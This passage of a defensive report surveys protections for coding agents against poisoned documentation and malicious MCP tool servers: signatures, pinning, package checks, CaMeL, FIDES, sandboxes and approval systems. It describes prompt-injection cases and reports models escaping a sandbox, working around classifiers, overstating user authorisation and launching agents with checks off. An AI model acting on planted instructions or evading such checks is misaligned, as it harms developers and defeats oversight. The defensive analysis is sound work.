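A server can change after a developer has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that publishers sign their tool definitions to prevent this. A definition includes the tool's name, description, inputs, outputs, version and permissions. The publisher signs it with a private key, and the client checks the signature with the matching public key before showing the tool to the user or the model.

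When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of the tool's definition. This short fingerprint changes if anyone edits the definition. If the server later sends a different definition under the same version number, the client reports tampering and asks the user to approve the tool again. A new version also needs fresh approval.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the key wrote the tool definition and that nobody has altered it since, but a malicious publisher can still sign a poisoned description. The signature also does not cover what the tool returns. Bhatt and colleagues suggest adding a hash of the tool's interface specification, which would reveal a change in the form of the results, but a documentation server can still put a false package name in a correctly formed result. The paper presents a design and a prototype but no measurements of attacks. The design would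 also need publishers to manage keys and clients to check signatures, and the July 2026 revision of MCP did not add signed definitions.

Trail of Bits, a security company, released a wrapper that sits between the host and a tool server and needs no cooperation from the publisher (*We built the security layer MCP always needed*, 2025). The wrapper blocks everything until the user has read and approved the server's instructions and tool descriptions, then stores ("pins") the approved text. If a tool's description changes, the wrapper blocks that tool, and if the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server.

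Pinning shows only that the text hasn't changed since the user approved it, so the protection depends on how carefully the user read it then. It suits a server like Context7's, which has two tools whose descriptions should rarely change. It can't work for tool results, which differ with every query. For those, the wrapper can run a separate injection filter and hold back flagged results until the user releases them, but the filter will raise false alarms on manuals.

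Trail of Bits also warns of alert fatigue. Some vendors change their tool descriptions whenever their product changes, and users who see frequent alerts may stop reading them or switch the wrapper off. The company recommends that organisations that see many changes have security engineers review them centrally. It does not report any test of how often users notice a malicious change.

### Signed documentation

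A vendor can sign its manuals too. Chainguard, which sells secured software components, publishes its documentation as a bundle for AI assistants. Chainguard's *AI Documentation Security* describes a nightly build from a single public repository. Chainguard signs the files, records the signatures in a public log and publishes evidence of which automated build produced the bundle. A developer can then confirm that their copy is the one Chainguard made, even if it came through somebody else's server.

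The signature would still be valid if a writer had mistyped a package name or an attacker had got a change into the repository. Chainguard also scans each bundle for passwords and keys that it might have published by accident, but not for mistakes that could mislead a reader. An agent that simply opens the web page does not check the signature, so the signature does not help it.

A team could go further and keep its own reviewed copy of a manual. That would prevent unannounced changes, but the agent would lose the up-to-date information that fetching the documentation was meant to provide.

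### What MCP's authorization rules protect

MCP began with no authorization rules, and every revision since has added some. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) traces these changes through the project's own records. The rules build on OAuth, in which an authorization server gives the client a token to show to the tool server.

| MCP revision | Main change to authorization |
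|---|---|
| November 2024 | None specified; each developer decided |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must state which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves through a document they publish on the web |
| July 2026 | Clients must check who issued a login response and keep credentials for different issuers apart |

The June 2025 rule stops a malicious server from obtaining a token that would work elsewhere. The July 2026 rules address a client that deals with several authorization servers, one of which belongs to an attacker. The attacker could trick the client into handing over a login code issued by an honest server. Clients must now compare the issuer's name with the one they expected, but only if the response includes the name, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) recommends but does not require. The July revision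 began to phase out the older way for clients to register automatically with each authorization server. Authorization itself remains optional in MCP, as the login company WorkOS (2026) points out.

Authorization rules determine who may call a server and which server may accept a token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) covers stolen tokens, intercepted codes and false redirect addresses, but sets no requirements for the text a tool returns. If that text contains a wrong package name, a developer with a valid token still receives it. Servers that provide public manuals may not require a token at all.

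Authorization still protects documentation indirectly, because it can stop an outsider from rewriting what a server stores. This was possible on some of the open servers that Wiz found. Dhamsania says that, by one mapping, only two of OWASP's ten MCP risk categories concern text that an agent reads, while the other eight concern things like credentials and identity. This is a good reason for companies to improve their logins, but for a server that only returns public manuals, the two categories about text contain most of the danger.

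The July revision may have given attackers something new to steal through injected text. MCP no longer keeps sessions, so a server that needs to track earlier steps gives the model a handle, a piece of text that the model passes back with later calls. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that a malicious tool result could get the model to reveal this handle or use a false one. Kale cites no real case, and a server can defend against this by checking that each handle belongs to the logged-in user who presents it. A simple documentation search has little need for handles, but the same conversation may include other servers that use them.

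### Checking a package before installing it

The safest time to catch a wrong package name is just before installation. Checking that the package exists gives little protection on its own, because it rejects names that would fail to install anyway and accepts any that somebody has registered, which may contain malware. Nearly all the invented names in Churilov's study were still unregistered months later. However, a failed check is a useful sign that the agent has made a mistake and should look for the right package.

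*Names Can Hurt* tested a stricter check that also looks for suspicious package records. The researchers gave a coding model ten requests, each naming a made-up package. The model used the made-up name once, and the check caught it. It chose a real package six times and proposed a similar name three times, which the check treated as nonexistent or suspicious. Six of the ten tasks finished cleanly. Ten requests are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a task can remain unfinished even when the check protects the machine.

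An agent should also check whether the package belongs to the vendor, for example by comparing the publisher's account on the package registry with the vendor's official repository.

Age is another useful signal. Several package managers can now impose a cooldown, a delay before installing a newly published version. Socket's *npm Introduces minimumReleaseAge and Bulk OIDC Configuration* (2026) reports that npm added one in February 2026. pnpm, an alternative to npm, has had a default delay of 24 hours since version 11, according to mcollina in *Configuring minimum release age across npm, pnpm, and yarn*. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) notes that Renovate, a tool that updates dependencies automatically, waits three days for npm packages in its recommended settings.

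Most malicious versions disappear from the registries within hours, mcollina writes, so even a one-day cooldown filters out many attacks. Datadog Security Labs found that a delay of a week, or at least a day, would have stopped the malicious versions of Axios, a popular JavaScript library, from spreading. A cooldown also works on a newly claimed name, since all its versions are new. Hertz and colleagues recorded their first installation in less than an hour, which pnpm's default cooldown would have prevented.

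A cooldown gives security companies time to find malware, but only if they examine the package and recognise the threat. Critics quoted by Socket call cooldowns security theatre because an attacker can wait them out. A cooldown also delays urgent security fixes unless the team makes an exception. The next table shows how the three checks apply to cases from the evidence above.

| Case | Does it exist? | Does it belong to the vendor? | Is it more than a day old? |
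|---|---|---|---|
| Invented name with no owner | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Unclaimed name that a stranger registered an hour ago | Passes | Stops it | Stops it |
| postmark-mcp, a week after the malicious update | Passes | Stops it | Passes |
| New malicious release of Postman's own package | Passes | Passes | Stops it for a day |
| Old version with a known vulnerability | Passes | Passes | Passes |

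The versions in the last row need a different check, against a public list of vulnerabilities, because the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's experiment did not catch such versions on their own.

Lockfiles protect packages that a project already uses. A lockfile records the exact version of each package, usually with a hash of its contents, so a later installation gets the same code or fails. It offers no protection when the agent adds a new package, because the package manager writes a new entry for whatever it downloads. An agent that deletes and rebuilds the lockfile to fix an error also removes the protection for existing packages.

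A private mirror is stricter. The company runs its own package registry, fills it with approved packages and has its agents install only from there. A package that nobody has approved then fails to install, even if the manual recommends it. Approving packages takes staff time and can delay a developer who needs a new library. A mirror that automatically copies everything from the public registry doesn't provide this protection. The company must also prevent the agent from using other sources, since agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests often accepted an untrusted source specified in the project's files.

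### What vendors can do

A vendor can correct a mistake once for all its readers, who would otherwise each have to detect it. It should test every package name, install command and link in its documentation, including its llms.txt files and the manuals for old versions. It should repeat the tests on a schedule, even if nobody has edited the pages. A command that works may still install a stranger's package, so the vendor also needs to compare each package name with a list of those it owns or recommends.

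Vendors can also help by registering the obvious package names for a new product early. Postmark had not published its tool server on npm, so the name postmark-mcp was free for someone else to register.

Documentation changes should get the same review as code changes, because agents may act on them within a day. Reviewers should check commands, package names and links in particular, because the readers in Kao and colleagues' study, who were editing only for clarity, did not recognise the inserted instructions.

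With npm's trusted publishing, the registry accepts package releases from a particular automated build, so the vendor no longer needs a long-lived password. This leaves a worm such as Miasma with one less credential to steal. An attacker who can change the repository behind that build can still publish a malicious release, so the vendor has to protect the repository too.

Vendors can manage their entries in third-party documentation collections. Owners who claim a library on Context7, for example, can control how the service reads their documentation and exclude folders of outdated tutorials or test files that an agent might mistake for current advice. A vendor that runs its own tool server should change its tool descriptions rarely and announce each change. Developers who pin the descriptions will then get few alerts and can tell a routine update from a suspicious one.

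## Limiting what a misled agent can do

Filters, signatures and registry checks all let some misleading text through. Other defences are meant to prevent harm when an agent reads such text. Developers can train the model to resist it, design the agent so that a page cannot determine which actions the agent takes, restrict what the agent can reach, or review its risky steps.

### How often current models resist planted instructions

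AI developers train their models to ignore instructions that arrive in tool results, and report how well this works in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI agents. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the competitors' attacks and kept 1,804 that had transferred well between models. It used them in 37 scenarios where an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stolen data, deleted files or an unintended payment.

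The table shows the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best result from another developer was 9.2% after 15 attempts, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. Most other models were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest at screen control, at 4.1% after 15 attempts. Its rates were 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, the two categories closest to reading documentation.

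The benchmark measures resistance to attacks that people had developed against other models. Anthropic reports only on models that the competitions did not target, because attackers tailor their work to the targeted models, which then score worse. Someone who set out to mislead Fable 5.1 would probably succeed more than 0.1% of the time. The figure also rests on just five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. In about half of the coding runs, a safety classifier passed the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier does the same with customers' requests, and the two models failed at about the same rate.

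In OpenAI's tests, its models resisted malicious instructions typed into a chat better than those that arrived in outside content. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections in OpenAI's October tests but 97.13% of indirect ones, a failure rate of 2.87%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. Fetched documentation is outside content, so the indirect rate is the relevant one. Comparing that 2.87% with Fable 5.1's 0.1% doesn't show which model is safer, because the two companies used different attacks. Both companies have since released newer models.

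### What a small failure rate means over many pages

If a model follows the planted instruction on a share *q* of poisoned pages, and each page is an independent trial, the chance that it follows the instruction at least once in *n* pages is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 0.5%, the chance over 200 pages is 1 − 0.995^200, or 63%. The next table adds the rates for Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Sol, treating each as a rate per page.

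| Failure rate per poisoned page | 10 pages | 200 pages | 1,000 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 99% |
| 2.87% | 25% | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

The formula counts only poisoned pages, which seem to be rare. If one page in 100,000 were poisoned, an agent would have to read about 20 million pages to encounter 200 poisoned ones, more than any single developer's agent is likely to read. But an attacker may need only one agent to obey, and many agents can read the same page. If 10,000 agents read a poisoned page and each has a 0.5% chance of obeying it, about 50 will obey.

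Repeated attempts are often less independent than the formula assumes. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers attacks on an agent that operated a screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 30. Evidently, attacks succeeded early in some scenarios and never in others. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

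### Tests in which the attacker adapts

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks shows how well it handles known attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences this way, including filters, special prompts and methods of training the model. Using automated search and human competitors, they broke most of the defences in more than 90% of cases, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

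StruQ, one of the 12, trains a model to follow instructions only from a separate, marked channel. Its developers had reported an attack success rate below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026). That review of 78 studies puts the success rate of adaptive attacks on leading defences above 85%. The figure is only a rough summary, because the review's count of defences is inconsistent, with 18 in the abstract and 12 in the list of contributions.

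An adaptive test is reasonable even though someone who plants a sentence in a manual usually can't watch a victim's agent read it and then try again. The attacker can buy access to the same model, practise in private and publish only the version that works.

Developers now run adaptive tests themselves. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports that adaptive attacks on coding agents, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, which had a rate of 0%, probably because the attacks had improved. The newer results suggest that training has made leading models much harder to attack in coding tasks. They don't overturn the findings of Nasr and colleagues, because a developer's test stops when its budget runs out, and an outsider may think of an attack that the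 developer's testers did not.

### Separating planning from reading

Training makes an agent less likely to obey a planted command, and a different system design can prevent the command from taking effect. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, which develops Willison's idea of splitting the work between two models. One model plans and never sees outside text, while the other reads outside text and has no tools.

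A CaMeL-style agent could handle the request for a sign-in page as follows:

1. The planning model reads only the developer's request. It writes a short program to fetch the library's documentation, extract the package name and example code, install the package, create the page and run the tests.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the documentation and stores it where the planning model cannot see it.
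3. The reading model goes through the documentation and fills in the fields that the program needs, such as the package name.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to each value, stating where it came from and who may receive it. It records that the package name came from the documentation server.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values against a security policy. The policy might allow an installation only if the package's publisher matches the vendor, and otherwise require the interpreter to ask the developer.

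If the documentation contains a command to send the project's passwords somewhere, the reading model may be misled by it but can't carry it out. The program has no step that sends passwords, and no wording on the page can add one, because the planning model never receives the command.

The page can still change the values that go into the steps. The package-name field can hold a false name as easily as a correct one, and only the policy can stop it. If the planning model's program has two branches, the page may also influence which one runs. Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to prevent attacks that only make the reading model's text wrong, such as a misleading summary.

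CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark with these guarantees, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. The drop in completed tasks is modest, but AgentDojo's tasks concern email, banking, travel and workplace chat, so the results for software development could be quite different.

CaMeL's protection also has a gap when the agent is programming. The interpreter treats example code from the documentation as just another value. But once the agent saves the code in the project and runs the tests, the code executes and can do anything the machine allows. CaMeL can control whether the agent runs the tests, but a separate safeguard has to limit what the code does when it runs.

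### Tracking where information came from

Microsoft's FIDES also keeps untrusted text from determining the agent's actions, but it doesn't require a complete plan at the start (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*). Every piece of information carries two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may see it. When the agent combines pieces, the result gets the lowest level of trust and the strictest limit on readers among them.

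A FIDES agent works step by step, as an ordinary agent does. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planning model only a name for it. The planning model can pass the stored text to another tool without reading it, or have an isolated model answer a narrow question about it, such as a yes-or-no question. It can also open the text, but this marks the whole conversation as untrusted. FIDES then blocks any consequential action that its policy reserves for trusted conversations.

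For the sign-in page, the agent could ask the isolated model which of three known packages the documentation recommends. The answer must be one of the three, so the documentation cannot introduce a fourth package or a new command. If the agent reads the documentation directly instead, it can explain everything to the developer but can no longer install anything by itself.

Ordinary software enforces these rules, so an attacker can't disable them with persuasive text. With its policies on, FIDES stopped all the injection attacks in AgentDojo. However, if a task requires the agent to read untrusted text freely and then do something consequential, the agent must either abandon the task or refer it to a person.

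The guarantee depends on accurate labels. A team might reasonably mark a vendor's official site as trusted, since otherwise its agents could do little with the manuals. But if that site recommends a package whose name nobody owns, as some sites scanned by Hertz and colleagues did, FIDES will treat the name as trusted.

### When the task is to follow a guide

Developers often give an agent a link and ask it to follow the guide there. An agent that isn't allowed to let outside text determine its actions can't do this, because the steps are in the guide. AgentDojo contains a small version of this problem, in which the user asks the agent to carry out the actions listed in a colleague's email. CaMeL's planning model can't write a program for those actions because it isn't allowed to read the email. FIDES can let its planning model read the email, but it then blocks the agent from acting on what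 it read.

A compromise is to let the agent follow the guide using only the kinds of step the developer has permitted in advance, such as installing a package, creating a file in the project or changing a value in a named settings file. A model without tools translates the guide into a list of such steps, software checks each one, and the developer approves the list. In the Antigravity demonstration, a hidden passage in an integration guide got Gemini to send credentials to an outside address. The permitted steps for integration work would not have included that, so the passage could not have added it to the list.

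Even with the menu, the guide determines which permitted steps the agent takes, in what order and with what values. It could combine a new package with a setting that gives the package more access than it needs. Chu points out that agents can cause harm through a combination of actions that are each authorised. A short menu makes bad combinations less likely but prevents the agent from following guides with unusual steps, so the developer has to decide how much control to leave to the guide.

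### Sandboxes, network limits and secrets

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, even if it has been misled. For a coding agent, the sandbox is typically a container (an isolated environment on the same computer) that holds a copy of the project but not the developer's other files. The limits also apply to programs that the agent starts, such as a package's installation script.

Sandboxes can reduce how often agents interrupt developers to ask for permission. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, because the agent could act freely within set limits. The figure covers only the company's own staff and product, but the reasoning applies more generally, since a command that can damage only a disposable copy doesn't need anyone's approval.

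File limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent with open internet access can send out whatever it can read. Even without network access, an agent that can edit the developer's startup files can add a command that the computer will later run outside the sandbox.

A coding agent usually needs some network access, at least to a package registry and a documentation server. The usual solution is an allow-list, which permits connections to named sites and blocks the rest. Teams need to choose these sites carefully because many accept uploads. Antigravity's default list included a service that anyone could use to collect data. GitHub is on many developers' lists, but Miasma uploaded stolen credentials to public repositories there. A team can reduce this risk by routing traffic through a proxy that lets the agent download from GitHub but upload only to the team's own repositories.

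The most dependable way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the sandbox. A coding agent can usually build and test a sign-in page with a test key that can't access real accounts. If it needs a real service, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the credential to each approved request, so the agent never holds the key. A hostile package could still misuse the service while the agent is connected, but it couldn't steal the key. Keys that expire within an hour and permit only one kind of request limit the damage further.

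Instruction and settings files need separate protection because their effects outlast the session. The sandbox can make files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md read-only for the agent, along with the settings that list its tool servers, run commands at startup or determine its permissions. The agent can still propose changes for the developer to make. Read-only access would have blocked the edits to CLAUDE.md in Shmueli's Context Hub test, where even Opus recorded a fake package. It would add little work, since teams change these files far less often than their code.

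Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that shows why the permission settings belong on this list. Copilot could edit its own configuration, so an injected instruction could make it turn off its approval prompts. Every later command would then run without the user seeing it. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025 by requiring an explicit step from the user before automatic approval starts.

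Sandboxes can have flaws too. During outside testing, Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, exploited a vulnerability in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but a capable agent may find a way out of a weak sandbox without an attacker's help.

Even a perfect sandbox has to let the finished work out. In NVIDIA's demonstration, Codex worked without internet access and still delivered a program with an unexplained five-minute delay. If an agent adds a malicious package to a project's requirements, the sandbox protects the developer's computer while the agent works, but the package runs again when a colleague installs the project or the company puts it on a server that holds real customer data.

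### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published a simple rule for combining such restrictions in October 2025, in *Agents Rule of Two*. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

A task that needs all three properties requires supervision, for example by a person who approves actions. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third property also covers damage other than theft, such as deleting files.

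A coding agent with a documentation server normally breaks the rule because it has all three properties of the trifecta. The table shows what happens to the request for a sign-in page if the developer removes one of them.

| Property removed | How the agent works | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It reads only documentation that the team has reviewed | Recent changes and unfamiliar libraries |
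| Private data and sensitive systems | It works in a sandbox with public code and test keys | Work on private code or live systems |
| Changes and outside communication | It reads and recommends, and the developer does the rest | Most of the benefit of a coding agent |

The second option is often the most practical, because many tasks don't need real secrets. But a company whose code is itself confidential may be unable to apply it strictly.

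An agent that follows the rule by having no access to private data can still obey a planted command and damage the project. Meta's diagram originally labelled this setup safe, but Meta changed the label to "lower risk" after Willison objected. The rule also covers only one session at a time. An agent without private data can add a bad package that a colleague's agent with full access later runs. A team that uses the rule therefore has to treat one session's output as untrusted input to the next.

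### People who approve by habit

Many of these designs refer the hard cases to a person, so they depend on how carefully that person decides. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, but the figure alone can't show that, because most commands from a coding agent are harmless and deserve approval. If 99% of requests were harmless, users who approved 93% would be too strict. Better evidence would be how often people approve requests they should refuse.

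In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt studied more than 25 million browser warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users. When the browser warned of a problem with a site's encrypted connection, Chrome users continued to the site 70% of the time and Firefox users 33% of the time. Many of these warnings were false alarms, so continuing was often reasonable. But both browsers were warning about the same kind of problem, so the gap suggests that a warning's design affects what people do and that approval isn't always automatic.

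Approval requests are less reliable when the agent writes the explanation, because an agent misled by a manual will sincerely describe the bad step as necessary. The request should therefore show the actual command, the destination of any data, and facts from outside the agent, such as a package's age and publisher. A reviewer who sees only a command and the words "required for sign-in" has no reason to stop, but would have one if the request also showed that a supposedly well-known library first appeared on the registry two hours ago.

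It also helps to ask the developer for approval less often. A developer who allows a network destination once, or reviews all the changes together at the end, makes fewer decisions and gives each one more attention. Review at the end suits only steps that the developer can still undo.

### Automatic approval

In some products, software now makes most of these decisions. According to Anthropic, auto mode has become Claude Code's default permission mode. One layer of auto mode checks tool results for text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on them, and a second layer blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently.

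How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same attacks as the first. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If they make exactly the same mistakes, 10% still get through. Both layers should catch a crude command to upload passwords, but both may miss a false step that fits the task. In the Friendly Fire demonstration, for example, a README recommended a security script, and agents in automatic modes ran it.

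Anthropic tested the classifier in *Claude Code auto mode* on a small set of real cases where an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked about 0.4% of ordinary actions. These cases mostly involved an overeager agent rather than a hostile page, so the miss rate for poisoned documentation could be higher or lower. A classifier with these error rates would be safer than turning off all permission checks, but it could be less safe than reading every request carefully.

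An automatic reviewer also relies on the agent to accept a refusal. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases where Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with permission checks switched off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and in them the model was trying to finish the user's task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists respect for automatic review among its tests of whether the model obeys restrictions.

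If a manual presents a blocked step as essential, an agent intent on finishing its task may look for another way to do it. The software that enforces the block should therefore run outside the agent's reach, with settings the agent can't edit.

### What each defence stops

Misleading documentation can contain a planted command, an install step for a package whose name was unclaimed until a stranger registered it, or bad advice that the vendor gives in good faith. The defences differ most in how they handle the last two.

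| Defence | Planted command | Unclaimed package | Bad but honest advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Usually stops it | Helps if the name looks odd | Rarely helps |
| CaMeL or FIDES | Stops it from adding forbidden actions | Helps only if the policy checks who owns the package | No effect |
| Sandbox without secrets | Limits the damage | Limits the damage until the project leaves the sandbox | Limits the damage during testing |
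| Network allow-list | Blocks many ways to send data out | May stop malware from sending data, but usually allows the download | No effect |
| Read-only instruction files | Keeps it from influencing later sessions | Keeps the name out of those files | Keeps the advice out of those files |
| Human approval | Works if the person notices | Works if the request shows the package's owner and age | Works if the person knows the subject |
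| Automatic approval | Stops obvious cases | Helps only if the reviewer checks the package | Rarely helps |

The entries for unclaimed packages show that even CaMeL lets the false name through without a check outside the agent. Chu argues more formally that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. Real products don't divide as neatly as Chu's seven-layer model, but the argument fits these cases.

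Of the three, bad but honest advice is the hardest for these defences to handle. Suppose a vendor's quick-start guide turns off a security check to make the first test easier and omits the step that turns it back on. There is no attacker, the source is genuine, and the developer did ask for a working sign-in page. Bagmar and Saraf's agents never caught a vulnerable package version before installing it, so a better-trained model may not catch this problem either.

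Ordinary engineering practice offers more protection. A team can scan for known vulnerabilities, run security tests that fail when somebody disables a check, and have a person review changes to security settings before the software goes live. Version control lets the team restore an earlier setting within minutes, but it can't take back data that strangers copied while the check was off. The tests therefore have to run before real users arrive.
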